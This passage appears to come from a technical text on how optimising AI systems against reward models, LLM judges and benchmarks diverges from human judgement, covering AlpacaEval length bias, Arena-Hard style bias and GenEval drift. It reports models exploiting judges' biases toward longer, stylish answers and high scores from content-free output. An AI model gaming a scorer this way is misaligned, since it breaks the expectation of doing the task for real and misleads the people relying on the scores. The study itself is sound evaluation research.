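More labels help only if the scorer's model can represent the pattern in them. In the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger proxies reached higher peaks with the same labels. LLM judges can also fail to use information present in their activations. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the better-looking answer is the worse one. Averaged over both orders of the answers, the judges' verdicts were right 45.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Classifiers trained on the judges' activations were right 84.6% of the time.

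Always choosing the shorter answer would have been right 79.9% of the time on that set, so Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features. The classifiers still reached 68.6%. Across eight benchmarks they averaged 72.1%, compared with 62.5% for verdicts averaged over both orders. Part of this lead may come from patterns specific to each benchmark, since the classifiers were trained on its human labels. Even so, a judge's poor verdict does not prove that its model is too small for the task.

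Scorers are also less reliable at comparing outputs of similar quality, which optimisation constantly requires. Feng and colleagues tested 13 LLM judges on answers from six models of very different strength and on six answers from a single model. When the order of the answers changed, the judges contradicted themselves about three times as often on the single-model answers as on the others. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then among the strongest models, were inconsistent on nearly a quarter of the single-model pairs.

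As optimisation proceeds, the scorer also has to grade outputs unlike those in its training data. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why unlimited labels would not solve this. Fitting a reward model to base-model outputs finds the parameters with the lowest average error on those outputs. If the reward model cannot represent human preference exactly, some errors remain, and they fall where base-model outputs are rare. Once the system writes differently, other parameters would fit better, but the scorer still has the old ones.

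In the earlier invented example about answer length, the line fitted to answers of 100 to 200 words led the optimiser to make answers ever longer. A line fitted to answers of 500 to 600 words would be $30 - 5L$, which would lead it to shorten them. Adding more labels on short answers would not turn the first line into the second. A scorer that could represent the curve would recover it from enough labels in either range.

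In practice labels are limited, and labels on base-model outputs provide little information about a system that has moved far from the base model. If raters have made 300,000 comparisons of base-model outputs, and a system 10 nats away produces only one in 22,000 of those outputs, then the system could produce about 27 of the 600,000 labelled outputs. Almost certainly, no rater has compared any two of these 27 with each other, yet the system's training now depends on such comparisons. Ackermann and colleagues propose giving more weight to old labels on outputs that the current system is likely to produce.

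In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much a scorer's accuracy depends on where the outputs come from. They used a simulated rater to label two sets of answers, one from a range of other models and one from the 2.8-billion-parameter model they planned to optimise. A scorer trained only on the other models' answers was right on 76.2% of pairs from those models, but on only 58.7% of pairs from the model itself. A scorer trained only on the model's own answers was right on 63.0% of pairs from the other models and 66.0% of pairs from the model itself. A developer who tested both scorers on the usual public data would have picked the one that was worse at judging the model being optimised.

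### Which tests of a scorer predict the result

Developers usually judge scorers by pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the scorer picks the output that people (or a simulated rater) preferred. But the earlier examples show that a more accurate scorer can be worse to optimise against. A score equal to normally distributed quality plus equally large independent noise ranks 75% of pairs correctly, and optimising against it never lowers average quality. Gans's scorer ranks 92% correctly, yet it leads the optimiser to the worst response. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that pairwise accuracy counts every error as harmful, although errors affect optimisation in different ways. For example, a scorer that wrongly ranks a mediocre output below a terrible one may do no damage if it ranks the best output first.

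*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test, in which people judged the final systems. The experimenters used each of nine popular reward models to optimise a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and the experimenters then trained its copy with DPO to prefer the highest-scoring response to one picked at random. Over six days, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on these systems and three unaltered models.

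The choice of reward model made only a modest difference. The best system scored 1,216 on the site's Elo-like scale, the worst 1,172 and the original model 1,178, each with an uncertainty of about 10 points. At those scores, people would prefer the best system to the original about 55% of the time. Four of the nine reward models, including the largest (340 billion parameters), brought no improvement.

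Accuracy on individual human votes predicted these results well, with a correlation of 0.77. Accuracy in a scorer's weakest categories of prompt predicted them slightly better, at 0.80, and Frick and colleagues suggest that optimisation exploits any weak area. A scorer's agreement with people on the ranking of 20 well-known chatbots had almost no predictive value. A scorer can get that ranking right through broad differences between chatbots, but optimisation depends on small differences between outputs of the same chatbot.

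Scores on RewardBench, then the standard test for reward models, correlated negatively with the results. The experimenters had picked the nine models partly for their high RewardBench scores, so the remaining differences between those scores may have reflected luck or tuning to that test more than quality.

Razin and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning also needs the scorer to give clearly different scores to the outputs that the system is likely to write, which accuracy doesn't measure. Training shifts probability towards outputs that score above the system's own average. If the likely outputs all get nearly the same score, their probabilities barely change, even if the scorer ranks them perfectly. Reward variance measures this spread. It is the variance of the scores over the system's own outputs, once all scorers are on a common scale. They prove that the training time needed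 for a given gain grows at least as fast as one over the cube root of this variance, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the lower bound on training time.

One experiment compared six scorers. Five were trained on different mixtures of the model's own answers and other models' answers. The experimenters made the sixth by squeezing the simulated rater's scores closer together without changing their order, so it was perfectly accurate. Yet in early training it raised the gold score more slowly than less accurate scorers did. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers.

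The negative figure is largely due to the choice of scorers. One of the six was accurate by construction but had very low variance. Among the other five, those trained more on other models' answers were generally more accurate on those answers and had lower variance. High variance also only speeds up training. When training ran longer, the gold score levelled off sooner with an imperfect scorer than with the simulated rater itself, and could fall. In best-of-n, where only the order of the scores matters, a perfectly accurate scorer is always the best choice.

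The right scorer also depends on the system. Razin and colleagues trained several language models against four public reward models, and the most effective reward model differed from one language model to another. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, report that reinforcement learning can give much worse results when the reward model and the system do not derive from the same base model. In their benchmark, a scorer must pick the one good answer among four, mostly on new prompts from real users, and popular reward models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. Scores on the benchmark correlated strongly with best-of-n results but were a weaker, though still helpful, guide to reinforcement learning results, so they advise against simply choosing the reward model with the highest score.

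Later work has also found weak links between a scorer's test results and the results of training against it. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to a better Arena-Hard score after reinforcement learning. Training against its 7-billion-parameter reward model mostly made the answers longer, while length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. *R-Align* (2026) studied LLM judges that give reasons for their verdicts. The judges' accuracy predicted the results of training poorly, but a stricter score that also considered whether their reasons were sound predicted them very well. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether scorers can follow the preferences of individual users, predicted results better than two older tests but still only weakly.

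| Source | Property of the scorer | Correlation with the result of optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | Accuracy on human votes | 0.77 |
| Razin and colleagues | Accuracy on other models' answers | −0.51 |
| Razin and colleagues | Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Razin and colleagues | Reward variance averaged with accuracy | 0.94 |
| *R-Align* | Accuracy of verdicts | 0.37 |
| *R-Align* | Accuracy of verdicts and reasons | 0.95 |
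| *Personalized RewardBench* | Benchmark score, for best-of-n | 0.26 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | Benchmark score, for reinforcement learning | 0.37 |

These figures come from very few scorers. With nine scorers, a measured correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.95, and Frick and colleagues picked that figure as the highest among many combinations of measures and prompt categories. With six, even a rank correlation of 0.8 could be chance. The scorers in *R-Align* all had verdict accuracies between 73% and 76%, a range too narrow for accuracy to predict much. They also included models trained for that paper to give sound reasons. Accuracy can still identify a bad scorer, but it is a poor guide to which good scorers will hold up under optimisation.

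## How far benchmark scores and human judgement have come apart

A public benchmark is a proxy score that a whole field selects on. Each team publishes the version of its system with the best score, and other teams copy whatever seemed to work. This selection happens even if nobody trains on the benchmark's questions.

Some of the resulting gains are luck. Suppose a team has 20 equally good checkpoints, and chance alone gives their win rates a standard deviation of 1.5 points. On average, the highest-scoring one will be about 2.8 points above its true win rate. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025), an audit of a popular benchmark for image generators, notes that many papers in that field report gains of 2 to 3 points over earlier models. Other gains would appear again if the test were repeated but still wouldn't matter to people, because they come from a feature that the judge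 rewards more than people do.

### Agreement across models and gains within one model

Benchmark designers usually defend a benchmark by showing that its ranking of many existing models correlates with a human ranking, most often Chatbot Arena's. A high correlation shows that the benchmark can tell weak models from strong ones, but a developer who raises one model's score may not have improved the model.

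Suppose a model's score is its quality plus a bonus for style. Across models, quality has a standard deviation of 10 points, and the style bonus has a standard deviation of 3 and is unrelated to quality. Score and quality then have a correlation of $10/\sqrt{109}$, or 0.96. Among existing models, one that scores 6 points higher than another is on average about 5.5 points higher in quality. But a developer who makes a model's answers longer and tidier might add 6 points to the style bonus and nothing to quality, which is an example of the causal form of Goodhart's law.

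The correlation would barely change. If half of all developers added the 6 points, regardless of how good their models were, it would fall from 0.96 to 0.92. If all of them did, it would stay at 0.96 because every score would rise by the same amount.

A correlation also depends on how much the models differ in quality. If the standard deviation among the best models is only 3 points, the same benchmark has a correlation of 0.71 among them. Versions of a single model differ even less, which fits Frick and colleagues' finding that agreement on chatbot rankings barely predicts the results of optimisation.

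### AlpacaEval and the length of answers

AlpacaEval began as a development tool for the model in the *AlpacaFarm* experiments and became a public leaderboard. A GPT-4 Turbo judge compares a system's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that the system's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the win rate. The designers randomised the order of the two answers but did not correct for length, because people had shown similar biases in the data the designers examined. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) report in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that the leaderboard then showed that AI systems could exploit the judge's biases more than they probably could have exploited people's.

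They tested this by adding a sentence to the prompt that asked the model either to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information or to answer in as much detail as possible. The table shows win rates against the baseline, both as the judge gave them and after a correction for length.

| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 (June 2023) | Claude 2.1 | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
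| Concise | 22.9% | 9.4% | 9.2% | 13.7% |
| Standard | 50.0% | 15.8% | 15.7% | 18.3% |
| Detailed | 64.3% | 23.2% | 24.4% | 24.6% |
| Concise, corrected | 41.9% | 21.6% | 18.2% | 23.0% |
| Standard, corrected | 50.0% | 30.2% | 25.3% | 23.7% |
| Detailed, corrected | 51.6% | 33.8% | 30.3% | 23.2% |

Changing one sentence to ask for detailed instead of concise answers raised GPT-4 Turbo's uncorrected win rate by 41 points. Claude 2.1 normally scored the same as the June 2023 version of GPT-4, but the request for detail put it almost 9 points ahead. Yet the uncorrected benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.94 with Chatbot Arena. No human raters compared the concise and detailed answers, so some of the 41 points may reflect a real difference in usefulness.

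The correction is a logistic regression on the judge's verdicts. For a model $m$, the baseline $b$ and an instruction $x$, it predicts the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer as

$$\sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline. In the next term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference, and $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly length is linked to the judge's verdicts. In the last term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction, and $\psi_m - \psi_b$ measures how much the comparison depends on it.

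Tanh flattens out towards 1, so each further increase in length has a smaller effect. For a model otherwise equal to the baseline, with $\phi = 1$ and difficulty ignored, the predicted probability is 68% when its answer is one standard deviation longer, 72% at two standard deviations and 73% at three.

Dubois and colleagues first estimate the difficulties $\gamma_x$ from all the models on the leaderboard together. They then fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a new model does not change the old scores. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and average over the instructions:

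$$100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

This estimates the verdict the judge would have given if both answers had been equally long. It still behaves like an ordinary win rate, in that the baseline scores 50% against itself and swapping the two models turns a win rate of 70% into 30%.

The correction reordered the leaderboard. One entry, an open model trained with DPO and run with best-of-16, wrote answers about 28% longer than the baseline's. Before the correction, its win rate was 34.9% and Claude 3 Opus's was 29.0%. After it, the open model had 30.0% and Claude 3 Opus had 40.4%. The largest falls in rank were generally among open models that had undergone preference training. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with these models having exploited the judge's bias towards longer answers. The rank correlation with Chatbot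 Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, but a resampling test gave a p-value of 0.07, so the rise could be due to chance.

### What length control leaves uncorrected

The regression uses no human ratings. It removes the entire link between length and the judge's verdicts, including any part that arises because longer answers contain more information, so it can overcorrect.

The length correction can also be too weak. The regression can estimate the effect of length only from instructions where the length gap between the model's answer and the baseline's differs from its usual size. If a model's answers were always longer by about the same amount, the length term would be nearly constant, and the regression could not separate it from a general advantage. A mild penalty on $\phi$ makes the fit attribute as much as it can to the model before length, so such a model would keep most of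 its length bonus.

Dubois and colleagues added this penalty because developers could exploit the correction. By manipulating the lengths of GPT-4's answers, the team raised its corrected win rate to 25.9%, although the same answers scored 3.7% without the correction. The penalty reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%. Researchers have also obtained high scores on similar benchmarks with output that had no useful content.

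Even with the correction, asking Claude 2.1 for detail raised its score by 5 points, enough to match the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The judge's bias toward lists also remains, because the regression has no term for it. A developer could add terms for lists or other features, but only for biases that somebody has already noticed.

Another uncorrected bias is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs. Dubois and colleagues compared three judges on the same answers. Each row of the table gives one judge's win rates for four systems against GPT-4 Turbo.

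| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

Mistral Large scored itself 13 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo scored it. It also scored the other three systems 4 to 10 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo did, so self-preference accounts for only part of the 13. All three judges ranked the four systems in the same order. Self-preference on this scale does little harm to a ranking of very different models, but a 5-point shift would decide most comparisons between two versions of one model.

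### Arena-Hard and the style of answers

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports 98.6% agreement between Chatbot Arena's rankings and those from Arena-Hard, its set of 500 difficult prompts. It reports a cost of $20 per evaluation, compared with $242 for human ratings of one system in *AlpacaFarm*.

Agreement was weaker among the strongest models. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) compared the scores of eight top models of the time and found a correlation of 0.81 between Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena. With only eight models, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.96. Arena-Hard correlated less with two sets of questions that have known right answers, at 0.40 for HELM and 0.51 for LiveBench. Chatbot Arena's human votes correlated somewhat more strongly with them, at 0.68 and 0.65.

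Feuer and colleagues then asked the judge to compare each pair of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, as well as overall. The table shows how closely each criterion followed the overall score across the systems tested, averaged over four judges.

| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
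| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

These correlations do not prove that style determined the verdict, because a judge that rated an answer highly for some other reason might also have rated its style highly. Feuer and colleagues tested cause more directly in a second experiment. They altered every answer from the best-scoring system, a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and had a judge score the altered answers.

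| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Made bland and repetitive | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Rewritten in a sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

Scores fell far less when an answer contained a false statement than when its tone was unpleasant, and less than when it was shortened. The changes were not equally large, since sarcasm affected whole answers while the factual error affected one claim in each. Feuer and colleagues also did not show the altered answers to people, who might overlook false facts too. But the lower scores for compressed answers match the AlpacaEval results, and optimising a system against this judge would do little to improve its accuracy or discourage needless length. The judges date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

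A later audit found that judges often departed from their stated criteria. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) gave four judges the same five criteria and tested how much of each overall verdict a formula could recover from the marks on the separate criteria. For GPT-4o-mini, the formula left 26% of the variation in verdicts unexplained. For a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, it left 71% unexplained when the judge reasoned before answering and 87% to 90% when it did not. Marks on most of the criteria also correlated above 0.93 with one another. The separate marks seem to reflect a single overall impression, which makes it harder to attribute the judges' verdicts in the 2024 study to style.

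Arena-Hard converts the individual verdicts into Elo-style ratings, and after this step the five criteria explained more than 99% of the differences in score. The 2025 audit interprets this as a sign that the ratings hide uncertainty. However, part of the effect is ordinary averaging, since each model's score is based on about a thousand verdicts. Averaging does not remove a preference shared by all the verdicts, and the ranking does not reveal it.

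### A judge tested on older stories

A judge can also go wrong because the models have changed since its designers tested it. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared short stories by reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, with stories by models without this training. The study used 20 story premises and 60 pairs of stories, 40 pairing GPT-5 with GPT-4o and 20 pairing DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Seven students of English or psychology read every pair without knowing which model wrote which story. They chose the better story overall and on five aspects of psychological depth, such as empathy and authenticity.

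The automatic judge combined several language models, which graded each story from 1 to 5 on the same aspects. The experimenters had picked the combination that best matched human grades on 97 older stories, where its correlation with the average grade was 0.644.

| Share preferring the reasoning model | Readers' votes | Judge's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 at its default setting, against GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% |
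| GPT-5 with more reasoning, against GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1, against DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95.0% |
| All pairs | 55.2% | 98.3% |

The judge and the readers agreed 64.9% of the time overall. This figure alone is weak evidence against the judge, because the readers agreed with one another only 53.9% of the time. By the formula given earlier, even an ideal scorer could match their individual votes only about 64% of the time.

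The difference between 98.3% and 55.2% also exaggerates the judge's error, because readers cast seven votes per pair and the judge gave one verdict. If 60% of readers had preferred GPT-5's story in every pair, a judge that always chose GPT-5 would have picked the more popular story each time. The difference in vote counts is a weaker explanation for the DeepSeek pairs, where readers leaned towards V3 but the judge chose R1 in 19 of 20 pairs. The judge and readers agreed on overall preference in these pairs only 30% of the time. Across the three match-ups and six questions, the judge's preference for the reasoning model was above the 95% interval for human votes in 17 of 18 comparisons.

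Writing style explains some of this. The judge gave higher grades to stories with shorter sentences, and GPT-5's sentences averaged 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. But the two DeepSeek models wrote sentences of similar length, so something else must have favoured R1. The older stories came from Reddit users and from language models of 2023, many of them weak, and differed much more in quality. A judge can do well on such a set by recognising poor stories, which helps little when both stories are competent.

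The judge had this bias even though nobody had optimised these models against it. A developer who used the judge to choose between training recipes would have seen reasoning training win almost every time, whatever readers thought.

### GenEval and newer image models

GenEval is a benchmark for systems that generate images from text. It has 553 short prompts, such as requests for two objects, a certain number of objects, or one object to the left of another. An object detector finds the objects in each image, a second model, CLIP, identifies their colours, and fixed rules determine whether the image matches the prompt. When the benchmark appeared in 2023, its verdicts matched human judgements for 83% of images, and for 91% of those on which all the human raters agreed.

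Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight image models released over about three years. Three people judged whether each image matched its prompt, which gave 23,226 annotations, and the majority judgement decided the result for each image.

| Model | GenEval score | Human score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% | +2.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% | −3.1 |
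| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% | −7.4 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% | −10.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% | −8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% | −11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% | −17.7 |

GenEval now gives scores that are too low, and the error differs enough between models to change their ranking. It ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash Image behind both Qwen-Image and Bagel, while people rated it highest. GenEval is also wrong about individual images more often than the differences in the table suggest, because images it wrongly passes offset images it wrongly fails. A benchmark can misjudge 17% of images and still give an average within 3 points of the human average.

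The detector was trained on an older collection of photographs in which, for example, dining tables usually appear from above with chairs or people around them. It accepted a table like this from Stable Diffusion 2.1 but labelled a clearly drawn table from Bagel as a bench. The newer models draw objects in ways that were rare in the detector's training data. This is an extremal effect, and it can occur even when nobody deliberately optimises against the benchmark.

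Drift of this kind makes models appear to have more room for improvement than they do. When the experimenters added detail to the prompts before generating the images, as current systems commonly do, people accepted between 94.8% and 96.7% of the images from the four newest models. GenEval's scores for the same images ranged from 79.6% to 87.2%. Human acceptance could rise by only about 5 points, but a developer could raise the GenEval score by 13 to 20. Most of that rise would have to come from making images easier for the detector to recognise.

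GenEval 2, the replacement that Kamath and colleagues propose, has 800 prompts with up to ten requirements each. In their human study, the best model satisfied every requirement for only 35.8% of the prompts. For automatic scoring, a vision-language model (which takes both images and text) answers a separate question about each requirement, and the score combines the answers. This score ranks a correct image above an incorrect one 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore, an older method that asks one question about the whole prompt.

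Developers have already begun to optimise for the new benchmark. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) describes a program that splits the prompt into separate requirements, checks each image against them, and edits or redraws the image until all the checks pass or it has made 32 attempts. This raised an open model's automatic score on GenEval 2 from 34.2% to 71.5%. Mun and colleagues did not have people judge those images, but they ran a human study on DrawBench, an older set of 200 prompts. There the program raised VQAScore from 0.856 to 0.896, but people showed no significant preference for its images over those of four other methods, either for fit to the prompt or for visual quality.

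The two results are compatible, because the GenEval 2 prompts contain many countable requirements and may leave more to correct. The human study was also small, with 200 pairs and three ratings per pair for each comparison, so it could easily have missed a preference of a few points. But it does show that any improvement that came with the higher VQAScore was too small for people to notice clearly.

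### Reinforcement learning and best-of-16 under different judges

The clearest measurement of how the choice of judge affects a comparison of optimised systems also comes from image generation. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared two ways of improving Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The first was a public version of the model that its developers had trained by reinforcement learning, with GenEval's detector as the reward. This training had raised its GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95. The second was best-of-16 sampling, in which an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model (the picker) chose among 16 images from the model without this training.

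The test used 398 new prompts and two automatic judges. The detector judge applied GenEval's rules with a different object detector but the same colour classifier as the reward. The other was a vision-language model from a different family than the picker. Before generating any test images, Bhatnagar specified in a written plan that the main test would count an image as correct only if both judges passed it. By this rule, best-of-16 produced a correct image for 58.8% of prompts, and a single image from the trained model was correct for 68.0%, a gap of 9.3 points before rounding.

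The two judges gave different results for the gap, so Bhatnagar asked people to judge the images. For each prompt, they judged one image that the picker had chosen from 16 and one from the trained model, without knowing which was which. All rows in this table describe the same 796 images.

| Who judged | Best-of-16 | Reinforcement learning | Lead of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% | 5.5 points |
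| Both automatic judges must pass | 58.0% | 68.1% | 10.1 points |
| Detector judge | 59.5% | 70.4% | 10.8 points |
| Vision-language judge | 77.1% | 76.6% | −0.5 points |

A second human check, on newly drawn images, confirmed that reinforcement learning was ahead, but by 6.5 points, about half the lead the detector judge indicated. Scores from the vision-language judge, which is the same kind of model as the picker, showed no lead.

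Each judge's error follows from how often it passed correct and incorrect images from the two sources.

| Share of images passed | Best-of-16 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Detector judge, correct images | 78.9% | 89.7% |
| Detector judge, incorrect images | 13.6% | 9.4% |
| Vision-language judge, correct images | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Vision-language judge, incorrect images | 34.7% | 18.8% |

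The detector judge wrongly rejected more of the correct images from the model trained without reinforcement learning, mostly on prompts that mentioned colours. The other model had been trained with reinforcement learning to score well on a detector and the same colour classifier that the judge used. This overlap cannot fully explain the difference, which remained when Bhatnagar replaced the judge's colour classifier with one trained elsewhere.

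The vision-language judge recognised correct images equally well from both sources but passed too many of the incorrect images the picker chose. People accepted 70.4% of the best-of-16 images. The judge passed 95.0% of those and 34.7% of the rest, or 77.1% of all the best-of-16 images. A similar model had picked each incorrect image over 15 others, so their errors tended to be ones that such models miss. Two other vision-language judges, one from another family and one four times as large, made the same kind of mistake.

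These differences are somewhat uncertain. The human gap of 5.5 points has a 95% interval of 0.8 to 10.3. Bhatnagar planned the human checks only after seeing the automatic result, and three people supplied all the labels. After correction for the number of tests, only the vision-language judge still differed significantly from people.

The average also combines two very different results. On the 79 prompts that asked for a position, such as one object to the left of another, human judgements put reinforcement learning 36.7 points ahead of best-of-16. On the other 319 prompts, best-of-16 was ahead by 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error. Training against an imperfect detector therefore produced a large, real improvement on a task the original model did badly. A benchmark with fewer position prompts would have shown a smaller lead for reinforcement learning, or none.

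The picker limited best-of-16 more than the supply of good images did. By the automatic rule, at least one of the 16 images was correct for 75.6% of prompts, but the picker chose a correct one for only 58.8%. A 38-billion-parameter picker reduced the gap people saw in the second check from 6.5 points to 2.3, though some of the reduction may be chance. On the prompts GenEval's own reward could score, it was a worse picker than the small vision-language model.

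### The size of the gaps

To separate the effect of optimisation from a judge's ordinary disagreement with people, an experimenter needs both kinds of rating for both systems. If $S$ is the automatic score and $H$ the human one, the gap due to optimisation is

$$(S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}}) - (H_{\text{after}} - H_{\text{before}})$$

In the image study, both systems had been optimised, so the gap between score and human judgement is the difference between the lead that the automatic judge measured and the lead that people saw. A bias that is the same for both systems cancels out. The gap cannot be calculated for the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard experiments, because nobody collected human ratings of the lengthened, compressed or falsified answers.

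The table includes two results from earlier sections, for Google's 2016 translation system and the *AlpacaFarm* system trained on simulated labels. Gaps in different units are not comparable, and the story figures compare single verdicts with divided votes. A plus sign on a gap means the automatic figure was higher than the human one.

| Kind of gap | Comparison | Unit | Automatic | People | Gap |
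|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | *AlpacaFarm* system, change after reinforcement learning | Points of win rate | +10 | −1 | +11 |
| Optimisation | Google's translation system, change after training on BLEU | BLEU points; grade from 0 to 6 | +0.81 | −0.02 | No common unit |
| Optimisation | Image model, lead of reinforcement learning by the detector judge | Points of correct images | 10.8 | 5.5 | +5.3 |
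| Optimisation | The same lead by the vision-language judge | Points of correct images | −0.5 | 5.5 | −6.0 |
| Optimisation | *EPIC* compared with direct generation on DrawBench | VQAScore; share of preferences | +0.040 | No significant preference | No common unit |
| Ordinary disagreement | GenEval on Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Points of correct images | 44.8 | 42.5 | +2.4 |
| Ordinary disagreement | GenEval on Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Points of correct images | 75.4 | 93.1 | −17.7 |
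| Ordinary disagreement | Stories by GPT-5 (default setting) and GPT-4o | Percentage preferring GPT-5 | 100 | 60.0 | +40.0 |
| Ordinary disagreement | Stories by DeepSeek-R1 and V3 | Percentage preferring R1 | 95.0 | 42.9 | +52.1 |

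## Whether the human ratings are a steady reference

Measuring these gaps assumes that the human ratings are correct. But human ratings can stay flat or fall even when the automatic score is accurate. The developer may have collected too few ratings to detect an improvement, or the task may leave little room for one. Raters may also become stricter over time, or judge something other than what the developer wanted to measure.

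### How many comparisons a small difference needs

Suppose people compare a new version's outputs with the old version's, and the new version's true win rate is $p$. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting that $p$ differs from 50%, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when the two versions are equally good. This takes

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

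independent comparisons. The 1.96 is the number of standard errors from 50% at which a result counts as significant, and the 0.84 is the extra margin that makes 80% of experiments reach that point. For a win rate of 52%, the top of the fraction is 1.40. Dividing by 0.02 gives 70, and squaring gives 4,900.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
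| 60% | 190 |

Measuring both versions against a common opponent, as *AlpacaFarm* did, is less efficient than comparing them directly because each win rate has its own sampling error. Detecting a 2-point difference takes about 9,800 comparisons per version, four times as many in total as a direct contest. With the 5,000 per checkpoint mentioned in connection with *AlpacaFarm*, a developer would detect a 2-point fall only about half the time.

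The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, but verdicts on the same pair of outputs are correlated. If their correlation is 0.3, three verdicts carry as much information as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.3), or about 1.9, independent ones. Spending money on rating new prompts is therefore usually better than spending it on rating old ones again.

Collecting more comparisons also doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. Ziegler and colleagues had people compare summaries of 1,024 Reddit posts for each pair of systems. People preferred the system trained on 60,000 labels to one trained on 15,000 in 79% of comparisons, but preferred it to one trained on 30,000 in only 40%. The standard error is about 1.5 points, so the choice of posts cannot explain a result 10 points below half. The researchers suspected noise, and noted that training runs vary considerably even with the same settings.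 To find out whether a method works, a developer has to train several systems with it and have people rate them all.

### Tasks with little room for improvement

Suppose the old version already answers 90% of prompts as well as anyone could want, and raters choose at random between two answers that are equally good or equally bad. A new version that fixes every remaining failure wins only 55% of comparisons, because it wins half of those on the first 90% of prompts and all of those on the other 10%. If it fixes half of the failures, it wins 52.5%, and the developer needs about 3,100 comparisons to detect the improvement.

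On the difficult 10% of prompts alone, the second of these versions would win 75% of the time, and about 30 comparisons would be enough. The developer should draw fresh outputs from both versions for this test, because some of the old version's failures will have been bad luck. The easy prompts still need checking in case the new version has started to fail on them.

A ceiling can flatten human ratings but cannot make them fall. The newest image models in the GenEval audit may be close to one.

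### Standards that change over time

In an early version of their experiment, Ziegler and colleagues had labelers grade outputs from 1 to 10. The labelers' standards shifted during optimisation as they got used to what the changing system produced. Someone who has read a hundred good continuations may give the next one a 6 when they would once have given it an 8.

A much larger set of ratings comes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors who prefer neither answer can declare a tie or say that both are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1%, and for the same pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs that had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 for a direct comparison,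 from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Eighteen models had enough votes for separate analysis. The share rose significantly for 17 of them, and the average rise was 1.40 points a month. Chen and colleagues then subtracted from each model's results the monthly changes they had estimated from unchanged pairs that did not include that model. This reduced the average rise to 0.19 points a month, although the share still rose significantly for three models and fell significantly for one.

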